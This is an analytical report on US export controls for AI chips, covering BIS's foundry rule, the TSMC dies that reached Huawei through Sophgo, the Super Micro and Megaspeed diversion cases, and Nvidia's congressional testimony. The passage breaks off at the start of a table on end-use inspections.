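For prototypes made on shared wafers, the association argued that the foundry usually cuts the dies apart itself, which fixes the transistor count of each die and reduces the risk that someone will package them into a more powerful chip. But separated dies can still be combined, so the small number of dies is a better argument for an exemption. As an alternative to a full exemption, the association asked BIS to accept a foundry's statement that a prototype has fewer than 30 billion transistors, even if the foundry doesn't package it.

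It also asked BIS to exempt the chips that foundries make to test their own processes. A foundry may send these out for packaging and then take them back. This looks like the safest of the requests, because the foundry is the end user and can confirm that the chips have returned.

The dispute over whether to count dummy transistors matters only for packages near the limit. For example, a package with 31 billion transistors, 2 billion of them dummies, exceeds the limit if the foundry has to count the dummies and falls below it if the foundry doesn't. The simpler estimate, die area times density, doesn't distinguish between working and dummy transistors.

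The timing of attestations affects more orders. A foundry that relies on an approved packaging company needs that company's attestation before shipping the wafers, when the package is still only planned. The association wanted BIS to drop this step for shipments to approved packaging companies. BIS would still have a later check, because the same presumption applies when the packaging company ships the finished chips, but it would lose a chance to stop a suspicious order before the dies left the foundry.

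Finally, the association asked BIS to extend a packaging company's approval to all its subsidiaries. Failing that, it wanted BIS to accept a parent company's attestation for a packaging site in a D:5 country. It warned that foreign competitors would otherwise take the business. This request is harder to reconcile with the rule's purpose, since BIS doesn't let foundries use their own packaging sites in those countries to overcome the presumption.

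BIS does not appear to have answered these comments point by point. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), BIS kept the 16/14-nanometre presumption in its November 2026 amendments, which suggests it did not accept a general exemption for small chips.

### The doubt about whether the rule applied

In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This cast doubt on the foundry rule, which relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement.

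Without that requirement, a foundry in Taiwan could presume a die was controlled and still send it to a designer in Singapore without a licence, because the rules did not yet require one for Singapore. The older requirement for companies with a Chinese parent company would still apply, but the foundry would find it hard to recognise a well-disguised front company.

Lawyers disagreed more about what companies could safely do than about the AI Diffusion Rule's legal status. Pillsbury, a US law firm, wrote after a decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that the rule remained legally in effect and that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. Mondaq (2026) also reported that the non-enforcement policy had not formally rescinded anything or changed the pre-2025 licence requirements. BIS's May 2026 guidance on the older rules did not settle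 the question for foundries, because the worldwide requirement dated from 2025.

BIS itself continued to treat part of the foundry rule as current law, since it extended one of the rule's deadlines in April 2026. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for authorized designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. But the extension concerned who could vouch for a chip, and did not settle whether a foundry needed a worldwide licence if nobody could.

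John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, raised this problem in a letter to BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, on 6 August 2026 (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He warned that foundries might think they could send unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks in the January 2025 rule. He feared a repeat of the case that prompted the rule, in which Huawei obtained dies from TSMC through another company.

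Moolenaar said that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and others had followed the rule throughout, and many in the industry already believed that the worldwide requirement still applied to them. His account of company practice was not based on an audit. He also asked BIS whether it had found any diversion caused by companies ignoring the rule, which suggests that the committee didn't know.

He proposed that BIS either issue guidance confirming that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries, or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate requirement for foundries and packaging companies.

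### The rule since November 2026

BIS adopted something close to the second proposal. It rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight, foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. This resolves the main doubt, because the requirement no longer depends on a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce.

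BIS also made the presumption harder to overcome. The Vanguard USA reports that designers located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or with an ultimate parent based there, can now overcome it only if they are approved or authorized. A low transistor count is no longer enough for these designers, even if the foundry packages the chip itself. D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 lists countries that raise missile technology concerns. Holland & Knight expected immediate disruption for Israeli designers without approved status, so the phone processor in the first invented order would probably now need a licence.

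Early evidence of disruption elsewhere is thin. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had held back several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked their compliance. An unnamed source told Nikkei Asia that the rule affected smartphone processors and chips for autonomous driving. TSMC had not confirmed the pause, and the report did not give the number of shipments or the length of the delay.

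Foundries had been subject to the 16/14-nanometre threshold since January 2025, although Tom's Hardware presented it as new. The new text changes who can escape the presumption. Tom's Hardware also reported that even a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM doesn't automatically escape it. This may reflect the stricter treatment of certain designers or the misworded sentence in the January 2025 regulation. The Vanguard USA quotes parts of that sentence from the new text. BIS could correct the wording after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

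Taiwanese foundries must also follow Taiwan's export controls. In June 2025, Taiwan's government added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its list of companies that need its permission to receive strategic goods.

Under the April 2026 extension, authorized designers must apply for approval by 31 December 2026 to keep their status. The original text ends that status 180 days after they apply, so a designer that applied on the last day could remain authorized until 29 June 2027. After that, a foundry could no longer rely on the designer's datasheet unless BIS had approved the designer. BIS may have many applications to review, since TSMC has far more customers than there are designers on BIS's first list, although some of those customers use only older processes that the rule doesn't cover.

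## The TSMC dies that reached Huawei through Sophgo

BIS wrote the 2025 foundry rule after learning that Huawei, which TSMC is not allowed to supply, had obtained a large number of TSMC dies through Sophgo, a chip designer from Xiamen, China. TSMC made the dies for Sophgo in 2023 and 2024, and Huawei used them in its Ascend AI processors. Neither TSMC nor the US government has published its evidence, so public accounts rely on a teardown, unnamed officials and industry analysts.

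### From the orders to the Entity List

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and tighter rules cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Its main alternative was SMIC, which was much worse at making large AI dies. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* puts SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work properly, at about 20 percent. Huawei therefore had a strong reason to look for another way to get dies from TSMC.

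Sophgo was a plausible customer because it had its own chip business and links to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. The House Select Committee on China calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and says it ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products.

The scheme came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart for clients, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported this on 22 October, citing people familiar with the unpublished findings. That month, TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities.

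In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI-capable chips of 7 nanometres or below to China, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025). BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. According to the Taipei Times, BIS also listed PowerAir, a Singapore company, after the South China Morning Post reported concerns that the company might have helped divert the dies.

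TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei in a statement on its website, according to Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. Huawei told Bloomberg that the Ascend 910B did not exist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. That is hard to reconcile with TechInsights' teardown of one.

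TSMC's statement could be true if it means that TSMC sold nothing to Huawei directly. Sophgo's denial is harder to explain. A die's layout is fixed before the foundry makes the first wafer, and the die that Sophgo ordered reportedly matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo therefore probably didn't design a chip for its own use that somebody later diverted. Huawei, or someone working with it, must have supplied the design before production began. Public accounts don't explain how the dies travelled from TSMC to Huawei, or what part PowerAir may have played.

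### What a teardown can establish

An analyst can identify which foundry made a die without reconstructing the whole circuit. Each foundry has its own manufacturing process, which affects the die's fine structure. The analyst can cut through the die, measure the spacing of its transistors and wires, identify the materials in each layer, and compare the results with samples from known foundries. The arrangement of large blocks on the die is less useful because it mostly reflects the designer's choices. Labels printed on the package or etched into the die may help, but a company that wants to hide a chip's origin can omit or falsify them.

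TechInsights (2025) confirmed that it had analysed both the package and the die of the Ascend 910B, but its announcement doesn't describe how it identified TSMC.

Photographs of a chip's layout are weaker evidence of which foundry made it. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, compared images of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made, with images of the 910B, which it attributed to SMIC. The 910B had fewer cores and other significant differences, which showed that Huawei had revised the design but not that it had changed foundries. SMIC may also have made some 910B dies, so the article may have been right about the die in the photograph.

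Identifying the foundry that made a die doesn't show who bought it or when. TSMC supplied Huawei lawfully until September 2020, so a TSMC die in a Huawei product could have come from old stock. A date code on the package may indicate when the chip was assembled, but the die could be years older. The die was linked to Sophgo because it matched Sophgo's order, which could be established only by comparing the die with TSMC's records.

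A teardown also can't show how many similar chips exist. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the chip research company SemiAnalysis, wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained Ascend 910B and 910C chips and that every one contained TSMC dies, but they didn't give the number of chips. If it was ten, chosen at random, up to about 26 percent of all Ascend chips could have contained non-TSMC dies, at 95 percent confidence. The chips were probably not a random sample, since the buyers had to take whatever chips they could get.

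### How many dies TSMC delivered

CSIS put the number of dies at more than 2 million, citing unnamed government officials. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made nearly 3 million matching chips and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. A week later, Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million and the value of the wafers at about $500 million. Their estimate apparently comes from SemiAnalysis's commercial industry model, so outsiders can't easily check it.

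These estimates are consistent, because "more than 2 million" includes 2.9 million. But they may not be independent, since analysts in this small field often talk to the same people. The House Select Committee on China cited SemiAnalysis for both the "millions" of dies and the $500 million, so its letter doesn't add a separate estimate.

The die's size provides a rough check. CSIS gives an area of 665.61 square millimetres and estimates that about 80 dies fit on a wafer:

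- 2 million dies ÷ 80 = 25,000 wafers
- 2.9 million dies ÷ 80 = 36,250 wafers

At $500 million in total, the larger number of wafers would have cost about $13,800 each. If only 70 percent of the dies worked, TSMC would have had to make about 51,800 wafers to deliver 2.9 million good dies, at roughly $9,700 per wafer. SemiAnalysis's two figures are therefore at least compatible, although the actual price and yield are confidential.

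The number of finished processors is smaller than the number of dies, because Huawei puts one die in each Ascend 910B but two in each 910C, and some chips fail during packaging. Patel and colleagues calculated that 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C, which leaves no dies for packaging failures. Industry sources told CSIS that about a quarter of 910C chips did not survive packaging. At that rate, 2 million dies would yield about 750,000 working 910Cs, compared with 1 million if none failed.

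In a later SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including those with SMIC dies. They believed that Huawei depended on its stock of TSMC dies in both years and would exhaust it by about mid-2026. The research organisation Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 processor, the Ascend 950, to rely much more on SMIC. The 950 uses smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks this is probably because they are easier to make without defects.

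TSMC must know how many wafers it shipped, and BIS can ask for its records. Either could settle the question by publishing the figure.

### The investigation and the possible fine

In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a Commerce Department investigation. Its two unnamed sources said the regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, which would be about $1 billion for wafers worth about $500 million. Patel and colleagues wrote at the time that TSMC "is being fined" that amount, but Reuters had reported only a possible penalty. They also described the fine as twice TSMC's profit, although $500 million was their estimate of what Sophgo paid for the wafers.

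BIS normally begins such a case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives it 30 days to respond. Nobody had announced a charge against TSMC when Reuters published its report. The House Select Committee on China still called the $1 billion penalty "potential" in August 2026. As of late November 2026, neither BIS nor TSMC appears to have announced a charge or settlement.

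Other cases suggest that the eventual fine could be far below the maximum:

| Company | Value of shipments | BIS penalty | Penalty as a share of value | The same share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | $136 million |
| Bosch (2026) | $72 million | $36 million | 50% | $250 million |
| Applied Materials (2026) | $126 million | $252 million | 200% | $1 billion |

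Seagate sold hard drives to Huawei, and Bosch sold it motion sensors and software. Bosch reported its own violations and cooperated, which usually reduces a penalty, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). Applied Materials paid the legal maximum for sending chipmaking equipment to SMIC through South Korea, according to *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million* (Novruz, 2026). Like Bosch, TSMC notified the authorities, but it did so in the month of the teardown, and it is unclear how much credit BIS would give it for that.

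Even if TSMC didn't know about Huawei's role, that might not be a complete defence. Heim argued that TSMC shouldn't have made this chip for any company headquartered in China, because the design was for AI. On this view, TSMC would have been at fault even if Sophgo had kept every die.

### What could have raised suspicion

The die's performance supports Heim's argument. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system has 384 Ascend 910C chips and performs 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That is about 391 trillion for each of its 768 dies, or a TPP of about 6,250. The strictest export limit since November 2023 has been a TPP of 4,800. A foundry that counted the multipliers could have seen that the die could exceed that limit. Sophgo could have declared a lower clock speed, but it would have had to be about 23 percent below the one Huawei uses to get under 4,800,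 and the lower limits for data-centre chips could still have applied.

The die's size alone also gave TSMC reason to ask questions, without any analysis of its circuits. At the density of 90 million transistors per square millimetre used in the earlier examples, a 665.61-square-millimetre die could hold at most about 60 billion transistors. Red Flag 19 applied above 50 billion if the product would also contain HBM. To learn whether it would, TSMC would have had to notice the memory interfaces in the layout or ask what the package would contain. Some of the wafers may predate the red flag, since the orders began in 2023 and the exact dates aren't public.

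The quantity is more ambiguous. An order for 25,000 wafers or more is large for a little-known AI chip designer, but a company with links to Bitmain might have seemed capable of it, because makers of mining machines buy chips in bulk. Still, TSMC should have been able to tell that the design was not a mining chip, because a mining chip repeats one small cryptographic circuit and has little use for HBM.

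TSMC had another possible clue in its archives. It had made the original Ascend 910, and the 910B, though modified, still had many similarities to it. TSMC could have used software to compare Sophgo's layout with the designs of former customers that BIS had since listed. Few other companies had the material to do this. TSMC's contracts would probably have had to permit the comparison, and a thorough redesign could have defeated it.

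The Ascend 910 combines a processor die, an input/output die and four stacks of HBM, but a customer can order the processor die alone, so the foundry may never see the rest. Before the details emerged, Tom's Hardware had considered it impossible for an intermediary to pass off such a complex product as its own design.

The public record doesn't show which of these clues TSMC noticed, what it asked Sophgo, or what Sophgo replied. It is therefore impossible to tell whether Sophgo deceived a careful supplier or TSMC failed to ask obvious questions.

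### Whether the 2025 rule would have stopped the order

The 2025 rule would almost certainly have stopped Sophgo from placing the same order in its own name. As a Chinese company, Sophgo couldn't become an approved or authorized designer, so TSMC couldn't have relied on its datasheet. The only remaining way to overcome the presumption would have been to show that the package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A single die has about twice that many by the area estimate, so it would have passed only if a more exact count came to less than half the estimate. Without such a count, TSMC would have needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused.

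A front company could still have used a false datasheet if it hid its Chinese owners well enough to become an authorized designer. CSIS was still optimistic that the rule would keep Huawei out of TSMC, even if Huawei used elaborate networks of shell companies. It was more concerned that an established designer on the approved list might act as a front for Huawei for the large potential revenue. Such a company would have real engineers and a plausible reason to order AI chips. CSIS also warned that Huawei could try other foundries, such as Samsung or Intel.

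In a September 2025 SemiAnalysis article, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed Huawei was still obtaining other chips from TSMC, which was making networking chips for it through shell companies and had also made its Kunpeng 930 server processor on a 5-nanometre process. They offered little public evidence. If they are right, the transistor limit may be part of the explanation, because an ordinary server processor or networking chip can have fewer than 30 billion transistors and so escape the presumption. TSMC is still not allowed to supply Huawei with such a chip, but the transistor count doesn't identify the customer, so TSMC has to discover the connection by checking the company.

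After the November 2026 rule, TSMC was reportedly cautious about new orders as well as shipments. *美國核准AI晶片銷陸引爆國會調查 台積電對陸先進製程訂單踩煞車*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN citing Reuters, reported that TSMC had asked affected Chinese customers to pause orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they obtained a US licence. Some could use only its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC declined to comment on the report but said it would follow the rules.

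### Why location checks would not have helped

A location check works only if the chip's response can be trusted. A buyer would have to break Nvidia's built-in protections to falsify the response from an Nvidia GPU. Huawei designed the Ascend die and controls its software, so it could have left out the location check or, if a law had required one, included a version that returned whatever response Huawei chose. TSMC could have checked the layout for the required circuit, but it could not have controlled the software that Huawei loaded later.

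Even an accurate location report might not have raised suspicion, because Sophgo was based in Xiamen and a chip in China would have been in the country where its declared owner operated. The violation concerned what the chip was and who had it. No one could have checked the location of the dies on their way to Huawei either, because a bare die has no power supply or network connection.

A foundry's record of each die would have been more useful, but only after someone recovered a chip. If TechInsights or the US government could read an identifier on the die, TSMC could look up the wafer it came from, its production date and the company it was shipped to. This could rule out old stock and might show which route the dies took. In the Sophgo case, the design alone apparently identified the customer, but it couldn't date an individual die. By the time someone obtained an Ascend processor and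 took it apart, Huawei had most of the dies.

### A data-entry error at GlobalFoundries

Screening can also fail when nobody lies. On 1 November 2024, BIS announced a $500,000 penalty against GlobalFoundries, a US foundry, for sending 74 shipments of wafers worth $17.1 million to SJ Semiconductor without a licence between February 2021 and October 2022. BIS had put SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging company affiliated with SMIC, on the Entity List in December 2020.

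GlobalFoundries attributed the mistake to a data-entry error made before SJ Semiconductor was listed. Its system did not correctly record SJ Semiconductor as a party to the transactions, so the automatic check failed to flag it even after it was on the list. GlobalFoundries itself reported the shipments to BIS, and the penalty was less than 3 percent of their value.

Sophgo was not on the Entity List when TSMC made dies for it, so even a perfect name check would have cleared it. The same check would have stopped GlobalFoundries' shipments if it had covered the packaging company as well as the customer who ordered the wafers. The 2025 rule makes foundries pay more attention to packaging companies, but it doesn't cover older processes. For those, a foundry still depends on its own records to identify everyone who receives the wafers.

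## Finished chips diverted after sale

Sophgo's orders gave Huawei dies that still needed packaging. Other buyers want finished Nvidia chips, already installed in servers. A foundry's checks don't help in these cases because Nvidia describes the chips accurately. The server maker, the chip designer and BIS each have some chance to find out whether the company ordering the chips will keep them.

Most of what the public knows about cases of diverted chips comes from official statements and from indictments, which contain only allegations that prosecutors still have to prove.

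### The Super Micro servers

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment in Manhattan against three people who had sold servers built by Super Micro Computer, a California company. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The indictment doesn't name Super Micro, but the company has confirmed that the case concerns its people, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

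The Justice Department described the chain of buyers in its announcement of the charges, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Brokers had customers in China who wanted servers with restricted Nvidia chips. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1, which sent them on to China through a logistics company. The chips included H100s, H200s and the newer B200s.

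Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Press reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods, but the department doesn't say how much of the remaining $2 billion worth went to China.

It doesn't give the number of chips either. If a server with eight GPUs cost $400,000, a plausible price for these models, $510 million would buy 1,275 servers (10,200 GPUs) and $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers (50,000 GPUs). In the same announcement, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which would mean that each server cost more or that the official was counting only some of the servers.

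As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to NonPro Archive's account of the indictment. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed access during audits, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

In August 2025 the company audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. The warehouse allegedly contained non-working replicas of the servers, while the real ones were already in China. The defendants allegedly used some of the same replicas when the Commerce Department came to inspect Company-1's purchases in December. The Justice Department says they set out thousands of replicas over the whole scheme.

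If the allegations are true, the first stage of screening worked, because the compliance team noticed that a customer's orders were too large for a company of its size and asked where the servers would go. But the team then relied on documents and visits that colleagues with an interest in the sale could influence. A list of sanctioned companies or a questionnaire about the customer would not have helped much, because the customer's accomplices worked for the supplier.

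The team was right to ask about the leases and could have pursued them further. At 10 kilowatts each, 6,250 servers need about 62 megawatts of electricity before cooling. A data centre of that size has a grid connection, a landlord or construction permits, and neighbours who know about it. A compliance officer could have asked the electricity company or the landlord directly. The team should also have questioned why servers were in a warehouse, since a company that pays $400,000 for a server loses money every week it sits unused.

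Nvidia's part in the checks is unclear, because the Justice Department's announcement describes only the server maker's audits and the government's inspection. The announcement also doesn't explain what first drew investigators to Company-1. Investigators later obtained surveillance footage of the replicas being prepared, and they describe encrypted messages about quantities and destinations.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, and to obstruction of justice. UDN reports that he admitted diverting servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to China, and that prosecutors accused him of lying to Commerce officials during the December inspection. The court plans to sentence him in September 2027.

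Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Sun's guilty plea doesn't prove what Liaw knew. Chang was still a fugitive in October. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave 2 November as Liaw's trial date. According to Ron Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026), the court moved the trial to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro.

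Tom's Hardware also reports that Company-1 was based in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Alibaba denies receiving them.

Super Micro is not a defendant and says the scheme deceived it too. It has cut ties with all three men. In August 2026 it said an independent investigation had found that its current senior managers did not know of the scheme. Company-1 was nevertheless hard to overlook, because it supplied one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

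### Buyers inside the United States

A smuggler can also start with a domestic purchase rather than an export. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against two men accused of trafficking restricted Nvidia hardware. Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* links the announcement to the political dispute over selling H200s to China. The department also disclosed that a third man, Alan Hao Hsu, and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty two months earlier.

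Hsu admitted smuggling. According to court documents, he and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million of the payment for the chips came from China. The two men charged in December, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, each allegedly conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. Prosecutors said Gong's group used intermediaries who claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports didn't need a licence. The chips went to American warehouses before leaving the country.

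A server maker needs no export licence to sell to a company in Texas, so it may do only brief export checks, or none. It sees an American address and a payment from an American company. A bank or an investigator with access to the buyer's accounts can see the Chinese money behind that payment, but the seller usually can't. The department's announcement didn't describe any checks by Nvidia or a server maker, or how the investigation began.

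Prosecutors later brought a similar case, charging Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English in late March 2026 over an alleged conspiracy that began in 2023 and included an order for more than $100 million (Lucas, 2026, *‘Do Not Mention China’*). All three are presumed innocent.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that rents out computing time on Nvidia chips. It denies wrongdoing, and nobody had announced criminal charges against it by early December 2026. Unlike Company-1, it had real data centres and was an official Nvidia cloud partner.

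Megaspeed, a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company, was founded in 2023. By November 2025, it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, according to a Bloomberg figure in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. This made Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Megaspeed's corporate chain ran through several countries. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* identifies its owner as Swiftdata and lists Speedmatrix, in Malaysia, as a subsidiary. According to the Reuters report *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, lent Megaspeed money through Speedmatrix in 2024. Speedmatrix pledged its whole business as security and had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year. The report also cites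 the Financial Times for the claim that Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to become an Nvidia partner.

The licence rule for Chinese-owned firms depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a loan from a Chinese company doesn't by itself bring the borrower under the rule. Megaspeed might therefore have passed an ownership check that didn't identify the Chinese lender with a claim on its chips.

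The Commerce Department began to investigate Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring picked up signs of possible diversion. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives the later dates from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments:

- In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
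- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list.
- Also in June, BIS agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive.

The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Neither department has published what the inspectors found.

Nvidia said it imposed the block voluntarily. In a statement quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), it pointed out that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List at the time and that BIS had not sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a sale to a particular customer needs a licence. This is a fair complaint about the government but a weaker defence of Nvidia's own checks, because suppliers must follow up red flags even without such a letter.

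BIS put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's block. During that time, a reseller checking the list would not have found Megaspeed. The delay may have had little to do with evidence. BIS had added no companies since October 2025, and The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* cites an earlier Reuters report that the government had held back more than 100 other listings to avoid tension with Beijing. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated warnings.

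In the listing, BIS cited a significant risk that the companies would pass advanced chips to unauthorised users or uses, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen*. The listing doesn't prove that Megaspeed diverted chips. Alibaba called the inclusion of Apex an error and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

The listing may also have less effect than it appears to. Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, told HeadTopics' source that it had no effect because BIS had failed to extend it explicitly to goods made abroad with American technology, as most AI chips are. That is probably too strong, since the November 2026 rule separately requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

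### What Nvidia's chief executive told Congress

In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That November, five months after Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed, he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

On 1 December 2026, leaders of two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, under oath for nearly 12 hours. In his prepared statement he said that Nvidia had complied with all export controls, that it had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any. But he no longer denied that diversion happened. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority, says he acknowledged reports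 of smuggling and called it a "complex problem".

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, has given differing accounts of what Huang admitted. In a written statement, Meeks said Huang had admitted that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. In WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Meeks said Huang had acknowledged the diversion of American AI chips but had not specifically said he believed they were Nvidia's. Lawmakers said they planned to release the transcript, which should show which account is right.

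According to the Republican summary of the session, Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had made or why it had stopped selling to the company. He said Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was responsible for export compliance and customer checks.

Teter testified the next day, also in private. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Nvidia had "probably had controls like a video game chip making company", quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). His remark is weak evidence of what Nvidia's procedures were, because it is a politician's impression of testimony that the public can't yet read.

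Huang was clearer in a public Senate hearing on 3 December, where he said that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He said the problem was several sales removed from Nvidia, among "our customers' customers' customers". CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that Nvidia employees had visited one of Megaspeed's data centres, and that some Megaspeed staff did not want them to examine the systems. Huang said Nvidia banned sales to the company for that reason.

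This helps to explain how Nvidia could block a customer and still say it had found no diversion. If the visitors couldn't examine the systems, they had no proof that chips were missing and no good evidence that they were all there. In November 2025, Nvidia should have said that it did not know whether chips had been diverted. When Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned Huang about the Bloomberg interview, he replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Warren had earlier accused him of lying when he claimed to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips. In her opening statement, transcribed by Hendrix (2026) in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, she said that some of those chips were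 reportedly turning up in data centres illegally, and mentioned a project in Shanghai.

Huang also said he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". If so, Nvidia's chief executive knew of official suspicion at least five months before the June 2025 block. An investigation is a strong reason to count a customer's chips and ask who rents them, even though it doesn't establish guilt and companies can't drop every customer under investigation. The most important question the hearings left open is whether Nvidia did this in 2024.

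Three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would hire a chief compliance officer and require customers to use its tracking software.

### What an inspector can establish

The 2025 visits to Company-1 and Megaspeed were what BIS calls "end-use checks", visits to see whether a buyer is genuine and has the goods. BIS can do a pre-licence check before it approves an export or a post-shipment verification after the goods ship. Its export control officers, based at US embassies and consulates, do many of the checks. Agents also travel from the United States, and other embassy staff sometimes help. None of these officials has police powers abroad, so they need the host government's cooperation and the company's consent.

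BIS reported more than 1,500 end-use checks in 2023, then a record. That total covers every kind of controlled product, including machine tools and aircraft parts, so it doesn't show how many AI chips were checked. BIS had only about a dozen export control officers overseas. If they had done all the checks themselves, each would have had to complete about 125 that year. CNAS noted in a 2025 report on chip smuggling that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region where both Company-1 and Megaspeed were.

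How much a visit proves depends on what the inspector does there:

| What the inspector does | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
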